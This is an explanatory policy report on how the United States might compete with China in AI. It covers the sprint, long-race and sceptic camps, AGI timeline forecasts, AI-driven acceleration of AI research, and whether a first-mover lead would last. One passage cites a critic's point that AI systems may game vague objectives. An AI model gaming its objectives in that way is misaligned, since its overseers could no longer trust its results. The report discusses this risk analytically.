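# How the United States Should Compete with China in AI: The Sprint, Long-Race and Sceptical Positions

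## The three positions and the choices that divide them

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and since about 2017 many American officials and company heads have called the rivalry between them a race. They disagree about what the race is for. Some expect a machine as capable as a person within a few years, and think whichever country builds it first will dominate the other for good. Others expect a contest lasting decades, won by the country that puts AI to work most widely and cheaply. A third group doubts that the technology will repay the money soon, or ever. A government might cancel a fighter jet to pay for data centres if it believed the first group, but not if it believed the third.

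### Terms

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, computers adjust those numbers by processing large amounts of data. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or do a task. Both need computing power, or compute, most of which comes from specialised chips in data centres. Training a leading model takes an enormous amount of compute in one long effort, while inference takes a little for each use, so the total grows with the number of users.

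A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Some developers keep their models' weights private and sell access. Others release open-weight models, whose weights are published so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Export controls require sellers to get a government licence before sending listed goods, software or technology to certain countries or users.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches human ability across most intellectual work, though definitions vary. Superintelligence means AI well beyond the best humans in nearly every field. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order of 29 September 2026 that requires executive agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. According to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), the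 order uses the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. Under that definition, a spam filter would probably count as SI. A federal announcement about "super intelligence" from late 2026 may therefore have nothing to do with AI that surpasses humans.

### Webster's three camps

Joseph Webster's *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (2025) sorts the people who work on AI and national security into three camps. Webster is an energy and security analyst at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. He defines AGI as human-level intelligence.

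The sprinters, as Webster describes them, believe AI is improving fast enough to reach AGI soon, and that the first country to get there will enjoy compounding productivity gains. Its advantage would then grow every year, and the follower would never catch up. On this view, training the best model matters more than any other use of compute or any other long-term security programme. Webster writes that Washington might have to cut back or scrap its next fighter aircraft or attack submarine. It should also expect Beijing to act aggressively, even violently, since Beijing would be facing permanent second place. If AGI then failed to arrive, the United States would have spent hundreds of billions of dollars while China cemented its industrial lead.

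The marathoners, who hold the long-race position, expect large but uneven change, industry by industry (Webster suggests finance, insurance, health and transport). They do not expect AGI by 2030 and think it may never arrive. They think inference matters more than training, because the benefit comes from people using models. Cost also matters, because waste adds up in a contest that lasts decades. Webster thinks most experts in both countries hold this view.

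The sceptics, as Webster describes them, think AGI is decades away, if it comes at all, and compare the present boom to the dot-com bubble. They worry that overbuilding will leave data centres idle and power plants without customers, and perhaps cause a financial crisis. They would fund AI only where its benefits are beyond dispute and spend the rest on things like ships and long-range missiles.

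| | Sprint | Long race | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| People Webster names | Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, Ben Buchanan | Kyle Chan, Bill Drexel, William Hannas, Elsa Kania, Harry Krejsa, Jordan Schneider | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor, Gary Marcus |
| Resources | Everything available to AGI, even at the cost of new weapons | Priority for AI case by case | AI "guilty until proven useful" |
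| Talent | Immediate visas for elite researchers | Science education at home, recruitment through partners, above all India | Digital literacy for the whole public |
| Energy and data centres | Huge training campuses, any power source, speed first | Smaller sites near users; solar, batteries and gas now, advanced reactors and a bigger grid later | Avoid overbuilding |
| Alliances and chips | Strict chip embargo; AGI itself then gives leverage | A lasting network of allies and "swing powers" | Allied chip controls may backfire, since Chinese overspending would be welcome |

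This typology comes from one analyst, Webster, who himself recommends the long race "for now". He argues that a country following it can spend more or less on AI as events unfold, while the sceptics have few hedges beyond watching and the sprinters stake nearly everything. The case for flexibility is good if there is time to switch, but the sprinters deny that there is. If the first country to AGI pulls away for good, a country that runs the long race until the evidence is clear, and only then sprints, will come second. Webster's partial answer is to prepare for a switch, for instance by laying the groundwork for a giant state-backed AGI campus. Beyond that, his hedge depends on his own forecast, made in August 2025, that AGI was unlikely in the near term.

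Some of these placements are out of date. On 12 September 2026 Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of frontier models, and Musk and Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed within hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Three of the four people Webster names as sprinters had now publicly backed a slower pace. Amodei wanted to slow down because he thought very dangerous AI might be months away, so the change hardly made them sceptics. Each of Webster's camps combines a forecast with a piece of advice, but someone can accept the forecast and reject the advice.

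Other ways of dividing the field show this. Jason Hausenloy (2025), an independent policy researcher, found three factions around the Trump administration: technology investors who want no restraints, national security hawks, and populists who distrust the whole project. The hawks all want to stop China from reaching superintelligence first, but some would speed America up and others would hold China back. Hausenloy argues that the more an official fears the technology itself, the more attractive holding China back becomes. In the most extreme version, the United States would give up its own superintelligence in exchange for an agreement it could verify. Officials who take that position share the sprinters' forecast but want nearly the opposite policy. Bill Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, ignores timing almost entirely and asks how American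 values might prevail in AI: through technical dominance, through the values that developers build into exported systems, or through international rules. Drexel, whom Webster lists as a marathoner, thinks lasting dominance is unlikely for either country and wants more effort on the other two routes.

Webster's labels fit arguments better than they fit people. The sprint position requires believing that AGI is near, that reaching it first would decide the competition, and that going faster is worth the danger. Someone who drops any one of these beliefs no longer holds the position.

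### Doubting the technology and doubting the race

The sceptical position holds that AI will be weaker, or slower to matter, than its makers promise. Objecting to the word "race" is different, because someone can expect AI to become extremely powerful and still deny that the United States and China are competing for one prize with one finish line. Matt Sheehan and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whom officials often ask which country is winning, reply that "Artificial intelligence is winning" and that nobody is ready for the result, so they evidently do not think the technology is weak. Senator Bernie Sanders, who has called for cooperation with China on AI rules, declared AI a "national emergency" in December 2026, as Giella reports, and asked Congress to pause its most advanced forms.

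The two doubts lead to different policies. Someone who doubts the technology would save the money or spend it on ships. Someone who objects to describing the competition as a race may want to spend heavily on safety and open talks with Beijing, because they think a country that believes it is in a race will act in ways that start one.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article that draws on a forthcoming paper by critics of the race framing, argues from Chinese policy that Beijing is not racing to build AGI. The AI+ Initiative, Beijing's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through existing industries. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions general AI only to say that China will explore its "development paths". The government also has not gathered the country's compute into one place,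 which a serious state-led AGI project would require.

The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said, however, that they are pursuing AGI, although they invest far less than their American rivals. Webster also relays a warning from the China specialist Julian Gewirtz that Beijing may be secretly committed to AGI, and published plans cannot rule this out. The public record therefore gives decent support to the claim that the Chinese state has not organised itself around AGI, but much less to the claim that China is not competing.

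### How the race reached Washington

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, issued in July 2017 by the State Council, China's cabinet, did much to start the American alarm. The plan, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), sets out three steps: to draw level with the leading countries by 2020, to make major breakthroughs by 2025, and to become the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan. The State Council describes AI as a new focus of international competition and wants China to build a "first-mover advantage". It also concedes that the country lacked high-end chips, major original results and enough leading researchers, and it devotes much space to uses such as medicine, pensions and city management. An American reader could see the plan as a challenge to the United States or as a programme for domestic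 development.

American technology executives have cited competition from China when seeking public money or opposing limits on their technology. Transformer traces this back to 2017, when Sam Altman reportedly warned American intelligence officers of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of public dollars to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. The National Security Commission on AI, an official body chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, publicly endorsed the idea of a Chinese challenge in 2021. It recommended more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment.

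In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad controls on China's access to advanced chips. ChatGPT appeared the next month, and three ideas took hold among senior officials: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and the first to have it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that whoever held it could dominate all rivals and keep them from catching up. Together these ideas make up the sprint position, which guided chip policy for a time.

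Lobbyists cited the race with China to argue against regulation. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission to the Trump administration on AI policy mentioned China more than 30 times and linked every request to it, including one for looser copyright rules. None of this refutes the argument, as Webster says of the sprinters, some of whom reached their view from technical evidence and had no financial stake in it. The critics have connections too. Transformer discloses that its main funder, a foundation then called Open Philanthropy, also paid for research centres that shaped the Biden policy.

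Biden's officials had used the word "race" to mean a sprint to a breakthrough, but President Trump's advisers used it differently. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, dismissed imminent AGI as a distraction. David Sacks, then the president's chief adviser on AI, used "race" to mean a competition for market share, which the United States would win if "the world runs on the American technology stack", meaning American chips, models and software together.

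### The 2025 AI Action Plan

The White House set out its strategy in July 2025 in *America's AI Action Plan*, which opens by describing a race for "global dominance" and comparing it to the space race. The plan has three parts: faster innovation, more infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. Trump issued three executive orders to go with it. They cover permits for data centres, exports of American AI, and ideological bias in models that federal agencies buy, according to *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

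The White House plan uses the rhetoric of a sprint, but the prize it describes fits a long race. The White House writes that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and collect the economic and military benefits. Ecosystem size is a long-race measure, and the plan never uses the term AGI.

Sprinters would still support many of the measures. The White House wants to exempt many data centre projects from full environmental review, open federal land to them, and keep existing power plants running while new ones connect to the grid. It also wants to extend export controls to the components of chip-making machines and explore location checks that would help officials tell whether advanced chips have ended up in China. Intelligence agencies are to collect information on foreign frontier projects.

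The White House's plan draws at least as much on the long-race position. The White House sees the bottleneck as "the limited and slow adoption of AI", particularly in large organisations, and gives health care as an example. Its remedies include places where companies can try out AI tools under a regulator's supervision, national standards for particular industries, training for workers, encouragement for open-weight models, and regular comparisons of how far the American and rival militaries have adopted AI. Abroad, the government is to help consortia of companies sell complete packages, from chips to applications, to any country that joins an American alliance.

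The two positions conflict over chip exports, because Webster's sprinters would hoard advanced chips, while a strategy of gaining market share requires selling them. The White House tries to resolve this by denying chips to adversaries and selling them to willing partners, which works only as long as the chips stay where the seller sends them.

The White House plan offers sceptics very little. It includes measuring how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks and studying its effect on jobs, and a sceptic would want those results. But the White House also asks for a "try-first" culture across industry, which is nearly the opposite of "guilty until proven useful". Some of the plan fits none of Webster's camps, including its research on why models behave as they do and its tests of frontier models for national security risks. Both the sprint and long-race positions involve attracting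 talent from abroad, but the plan does not mention visas and concentrates on training Americans, including electricians for data centres.

Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council complained that without knowing where the race is going "it will be hard to say when we've won". The complaint is fair, because if a strategy has no defined goal, officials cannot use it to decide when to stop spending or which of two useful things to give up.

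### Who decides

The federal government controls less of American AI development than talk of a national strategy suggests. By Webster's figures, private investment in American AI was $109 billion in 2024, about 33 times the $3.3 billion the federal government spent on AI research and development in fiscal year 2025. Private money would fund most of an American sprint, and the government would shape it through what it permits, forbids and buys.

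Anyone choosing among the positions has to judge how near AGI is, what arriving first would be worth, and who is ahead. No office in Washington settles those questions for everybody else. Six decisions depend on the answers:

- Which chips China may buy or rent. The president sets the line, the Commerce Department writes the rules and issues the licences, and Congress can change either by law.
- How to supply data centres with electricity. Companies pick the sites and pay for the power. Federal agencies control federal land and many environmental permits, and state regulators and utilities control much of the rest.
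- Which researchers to admit, train and keep. Congress writes immigration law and funds university research, federal agencies decide on visas, and companies compete on pay.
- Which countries to take as partners. The president and the State Department negotiate. Under the Action Plan the Commerce Department selects the export packages.
- Whether to slow down, and whether to negotiate with Beijing over it. Companies still largely decide when to train and release a model. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) describes a June 2026 order that asks them for a month's access before release, where an earlier draft had 90 days, and in September company heads signed a voluntary framework for policing themselves, as Leong reported in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (2026). Binding limits would take an act of Congress, and a bargain with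 China would take the president.
- How to divide money between AI and everything else. Congress appropriates the public share, mostly from what the president and the Pentagon request. Company boards and their investors decide the far larger private one.

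## Judging how near AGI is

A planner who expects AGI in 2028 will disagree with one who expects it in 2060 about almost every purchase, so planning has to start with the timeline. People who argue about the timeline are often debating both how fast AI gains new abilities and how fast those abilities change the economy. The best-known sceptics base most of their case on the economy, which matters when judging whether the events of 2026 proved them wrong.

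### The sceptical case

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue at length that AI belongs in the same class as electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything but took decades. They think both utopians and doomsayers are wrong to treat AI as something like a new species.

In their argument, an invention goes through four steps. Researchers find a method, companies turn it into products, some people start to use the products, and eventually organisations rearrange their work around them. In slides that share the essay's title, Narayanan gives the example of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The models are the method, and a code editor with a model built in is a product. The early adopters are individuals who use the editor to make simple apps. In the last step, people would expect software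 tailored to each of them.

Turning a method into a product is slow because the product has to be reliable. A model that gives the right answer nine times in ten can work well in a demonstration, but a customer who relies on it will get a wrong answer within the day. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, don't help much in spotting this. For example, passing the bar exam doesn't show that a model can do a lawyer's daily work, which is different from answering exam questions.

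Adoption is even slower where mistakes can kill people. One example is a sepsis-prediction tool that the health-records company Epic sold to hospitals. It looked accurate in internal checks, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor, who cite this case, expect the use of AI in such fields to lag decades behind the technology.

The last step requires people to redesign their work. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The gains came after they had rebuilt their factory floors to give each machine its own motor and retrained all their workers, which took about forty years.

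Narayanan and Kapoor reject the comparison with nuclear weapons for the same reason. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they point out that the Manhattan Project had a goal anyone could recognise once the scientists reached it, and that the bomb changed the war within weeks. They think AGI would have neither property. When the economist Tyler Cowen declared in April 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model was AGI, no abrupt change followed. Even if a system were plainly AGI, companies would have to build products with it, cautious buyers would have to adopt them and workplaces would have to reorganise, so in their view "there is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts".

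Many readers took all this as a prediction that AI would stall. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable, and that anyone who had come to agree with them because OpenAI's GPT-5 was a disappointment had possibly misunderstood the thesis. By the same reasoning, a very capable model would not refute their view of the economy.

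In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) and many later essays, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued that systems trained to find patterns in huge amounts of text do well on problems that resemble their training data but are unreliable on others. They also produce falsehoods that sound confident. Marcus does not think more data and chips will fix this, and wants researchers to combine such systems with explicit rules and symbols of the kind ordinary programs use. Because his claim is about what AI can do, progress in the laboratory counts directly against it.

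### Mathematics and AI research in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar reward. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that it took 88 hours. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers who had published at leading conferences, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054, according to the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, was one of the few to predict it, in July 2025, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

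In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed it was time to panic if AI solved a Millennium problem. He has lost patience with people who respond to each success by naming a harder test. His complaint is fair to anyone who said AI would never do original mathematics, but less fair to Narayanan and Kapoor, who chose economic change as their test before the proofs arrived.

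Patel quotes a narrower objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields of mathematics, as opposed to proving what people have already conjectured. Patel accepts this but replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without that ability. He adds that the ability matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because mathematicians want to understand things, whereas an AI company mostly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better. An AI system can find that out by testing thousands of changes.

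The case for short timelines rests mainly on the idea that AI could do AI research. If it can, each model helps build a better one, and progress could accelerate. This is called recursive self-improvement, or an intelligence explosion if it happens very fast. Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption would not apply, because an AI company can use its own model without first persuading an outside body such as a hospital board, and its staff know the model better than anyone else.

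Adoption inside these companies has been quick. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that, as of August 2026, the company's model Claude was leading about 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from July's work records and internal messages into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude graded AI's part in it on a six-level scale. "Leads" means AI does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work reached at least the level of collaboration, and none was fully autonomous.

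Claude graded its own work for a company that sells Claude. Even if the grades are right, the share of tasks done by AI doesn't measure how much faster research is going. A laboratory could hand a quarter of its work to machines and gain little speed if everyone still has to wait for the same experiments to finish.

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October examining how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. It had data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, by the technology writer Ben Lorica (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about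 80% of the acceleration. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

The estimated doubling is uncertain. By Lorica's account, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the strongest evidence. METR adds that much of the hidden material had several plausible interpretations. Still, the finding went against what METR's own team had expected, which is some reassurance that METR did not simply find what it was looking for. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's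 *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) says she thinks Anthropic has already reached what its own safety policy calls dramatic acceleration. The policy defines this as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, the naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That forecast depends heavily on the acceleration compounding, and METR measured only one doubling at one company. Forecasters now disagree about whether a second doubling will follow, and whether it will come sooner than the first.

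### The forecasters and their record

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His change of mind is more interesting than another prediction from a company head because he had argued for about a year and a half that models' weakness at learning limits how useful they are.

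Two weeks later he interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo thinks there is a more than 50% chance of an intelligence explosion that surpasses every human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at about 20%.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
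| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | AI research fully automated | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion that surpasses every human expert | More than 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Intelligence explosion that surpasses every human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Kokotajlo and Erdil differ mainly over what happens if the supply of chips stays fixed. Kokotajlo expects better AI to keep finding better ways to use the same chips, so that perhaps ten years of progress fit into a few months. Erdil thinks such a loop is possible but that nobody has enough evidence to count on it. Both said that the gap between 20% and 50% is not that large, and that either figure is reason enough to have a plan.

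Another objection is that researchers can't automate work they can't score. Cindy Wu, a critic, told Patel that most of the work of building AGI lies in turning vague goals into measures that a system can pursue without gaming them. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also paid for a study of progress since 2019 in pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. Better data explained more of the gains than better designs did, and the data had improved mainly through filtering and synthetic text, which is ordinary work for AI researchers. His answer is decent for the early stages of training but weaker for office work, where nobody agrees on a score. Patel himself says that current AI is worse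 than people at almost everything, and that the model that can solve a Millennium problem cannot edit his videos.

We can't check forecasts for 2030 yet, so the best alternative is to check those that have come due. Todd scored 18 months of them in October 2026. In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and 97% in 2030. He expected faster progress than most, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he had guessed 23% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year before then.

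According to Todd, superforecasters, the people with the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated the speed of AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better. The heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, and someone who assumed that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, has turned out to be one of the more accurate forecasts, though many readers took it for science fiction. Events have moved 70–90% as fast as it described, a figure Todd takes from the AI Futures Project itself.

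Todd has a stake in this, having argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. He has made only five formal forecasts. Three fell within his stated range, and two predicted much slower progress than occurred. Not every group did as badly as he suggests. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, later graded by the research group Epoch AI, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Respondents underestimated scores by 20 percentage points on a test of hacking skills and by about 13 on a test of simple computer use. Informed people forecasting one year ahead were therefore roughly right or expected somewhat slower progress than occurred, but they did much worse in 2026, when progress sped up.

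### The economy so far

Although Todd documents how badly most people underestimated AI, he notes that it has not had a large effect on GDP or employment so far. Patel suggests this is partly because AI is best at well-defined coding tasks, which are a small fraction of information technology, and he roughly estimates that information technology is only 1% of the economy.

AI companies' sales have grown enormously but are still small relative to the American economy. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two had passed $100 billion by July. That is about a third of one per cent of the more than $30 trillion the American economy produces each year, and some of the revenue comes from customers abroad. Use of AI at work was also still small at the end of 2025, when people did 5.7% of work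 tasks with its help, though forecasters had expected only 4%.

The prediction that AI's abilities would grow slowly has proved wrong. Plans that still assume language models have stopped improving rely on a failed forecast, and the stronger versions of Marcus's forecast failed too. His narrower complaint that the models are unreliable has held up better, as Patel's video editing example suggests.

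The claim that economic change will be slow has not been refuted, but it has hardly been tested. Todd and most other forecasters also expected no large effect on GDP or jobs by now, so the absence of one in 2026 doesn't favour either sprinters or sceptics. Sceptics expect retraining and regulation to limit how fast AI spreads, however capable it becomes. Sprinters expect these delays to shrink once AI can do a whole job, because an employer could then use it without reorganising the workplace around it. A few years of unusually fast productivity growth would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Kokotajlo's view would be in serious doubt if laboratories automated most of their research in 2027 and progress barely sped up.

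Webster's advice to run the long race rests partly on his 2025 forecast that AGI was not near, a premise that now deserves much less confidence. Even Erdil, the more cautious side in the debate with Kokotajlo, gives a one-in-five chance of something far beyond AGI within about two years. That chance is too high for planners to ignore, just as it would be if the risk were war. But there is still a four-in-five chance that this won't happen by then, in which case the money spent and the submarines cancelled for a sprint could have been put to other uses.

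### Checking a timeline claim

Judging an AGI forecast starts with what exactly the forecaster expects to happen. Webster's "human-level intelligence" could cover anything from passing most exams to holding most jobs. Erdil gives a 20% chance of a sudden explosion and a middle estimate of 2040 for automating everything. These figures describe different events, so they don't contradict each other, but a headline that used only one could make him look like either a believer or a doubter. If a claim about AGI names no event that an outsider could recognise, nobody can later show it was wrong, and it is a poor basis for a budget.

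Many short timelines rest on METR's time horizon, the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model completes about half the time. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, found that it was growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and took this to suggest AGI in about three years, though it expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. But METR has been running out of tasks long enough to test the best models. Its estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In November, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measuring these abilities is becoming more difficult. The time horizon also covers only software tasks, so a jump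 in it is no evidence about AI's abilities in nursing or shipbuilding.

Surveying people who use AI tools does not settle how near AGI is. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed the report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample and its framing, and because earlier METR research had found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

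Company heads benefit from a belief in short timelines because it attracts investors and public money, while sceptics have books and reputations at stake. These motives are a reason to check both sides' claims against independent work such as METR's, but a poor reason to dismiss those claims. Company heads have an interest in the answer, yet on Todd's scoring they have forecast better than the superforecasters.

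Last, it helps to look up a forecaster's earlier predictions and to favour people who wrote down numbers. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she was publicly calling that forecast much too conservative, which makes her next one easier to weigh. The width of a forecast's range matters as well as its middle. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, asked people for ranges they were 90% sure of on a set of AI questions. Their answers were so narrow and scattered that on a typical question at most half of them could turn out right, even though people were free to give wider ranges, such as "between 0 and 100" where the question allowed it.

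## Judging whether arriving first would settle the competition

Even if AGI is only a few years away, the first country to build it may not win anything permanent. The United States built the first atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union had one four years later. Sprinters think AGI would be different, and they need five beliefs to reach that conclusion:

1. AI that can do AI research will speed up its own improvement.
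2. A small lead will therefore grow, or at least last long enough to use.
3. The leader can turn its lead into lasting military and economic dominance.
4. China is after the same prize.
5. The United States can go at full speed and still control what it builds.

The prize for arriving first is a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in a 2014 book to mean "complete world domination", according to the writer Dan Wang, whom Sam Roggeveen quotes in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* That requires much more than having the best army or the largest economy, since the United States has had both for decades and still can't dictate to China.

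### The sprint argument and what came of it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that arriving first would settle the competition in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published in June 2024. He argued in the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence* that AI could easily match the best AI researchers by the end of 2027. He expected companies to have enough chips by then to run perhaps 100 million copies of such a researcher, compared with the few hundred people employed at a leading laboratory. The copies could fit ten years of improvement in algorithms into a year or less. He compared this to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, or from a preschooler to a smart high-school student, but starting from the level of an expert.

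Another chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, uses the Gulf War of 1991 to illustrate what this would do for an army. The American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years over an Iraqi force of similar size. The ground war took 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could produce an equally one-sided war, because the leader would get through decades of weapons research in that time. If AI improved fast enough, a lead of a few months might suffice. He thought the advantage would hold even against a nuclear power, because better sensors would find its submarines, tiny drones would sabotage its launchers, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile it had left.

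Five months later this reasoning reached Congress. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an expert panel that advises Congress, made 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*. The first was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a "DX" rating for their supplies, which moves an order to the front of the queue for defence goods. Its definition of AGI included surpassing "the sharpest human minds at every task", which most people would call superintelligence.

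All 12 commissioners voted for the report. The same day, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that their evidence of a Chinese race to AGI was "threadbare". The introduction to the report's summary supports his criticism, since it mentions AI only in a list of industries that China subsidises, after aviation, batteries and robotics.

In early 2025 commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". The executive branch did not take it up. The Action Plan of July 2025 never mentions AGI, and that December President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its second most powerful chip, the H200. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) treats such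 sales as a sign that Washington has not raced consistently. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blogger's scoring of the 2024 essay's forecasts, rates them better on computing and electricity than on politics.

### How long a lead would last

The idea that AI will speed up its own development has held up best so far. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. That is far below the tenfold acceleration Aschenbrenner expected by 2028, but it is in the direction he predicted.

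Aschenbrenner thought the most serious obstacle was a limited supply of chips, the point that divides Kokotajlo and Erdil. But he guessed that automated researchers would use the chips at least ten times as well as people do, by avoiding bugs and trying ideas on small models first. Colleagues at AI companies had said that avoiding such mistakes could save a factor of three to ten on most projects, which is suggestive but not a measurement. His friend James Bradbury had a good objection: if more researchers would speed up progress so much, why do the tens of thousands of academics in the field contribute so little to the leading laboratories?

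If the acceleration comes anyway, China may follow the same path six months behind. By Aschenbrenner's figures, better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, each year. At that pace, a rival six months behind needs about 1.8 times as much compute as the leader. If the acceleration brought five orders of magnitude in a year, the rival would need about 300 times as much. The gap in ability would grow enormously, but the rival would still be only six months behind, and its own progress would take off when it reached the same point. For the gap in time to widen as well, the leader must use its better AI to get something the follower can't, such as far more chips, or to stop the follower directly. Otherwise, the leader must use its six months to do something the rival cannot undo.

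Recent leads have been short. Alvin Graylin, who spent 35 years building American companies' technology businesses in China, gives two examples in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. In 2025 the most popular model among users of the programming tool Cursor changed nearly every month. In 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model drew attention for its skill at hacking, but new benchmarks soon showed that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, was about as good. Wang is not sceptical about AI itself, but doubts that arriving first would give a decisive advantage. Wang expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if an American one achieves superintelligence, and thinks the United States would then have a monopoly only if its advantage were decisive immediately.

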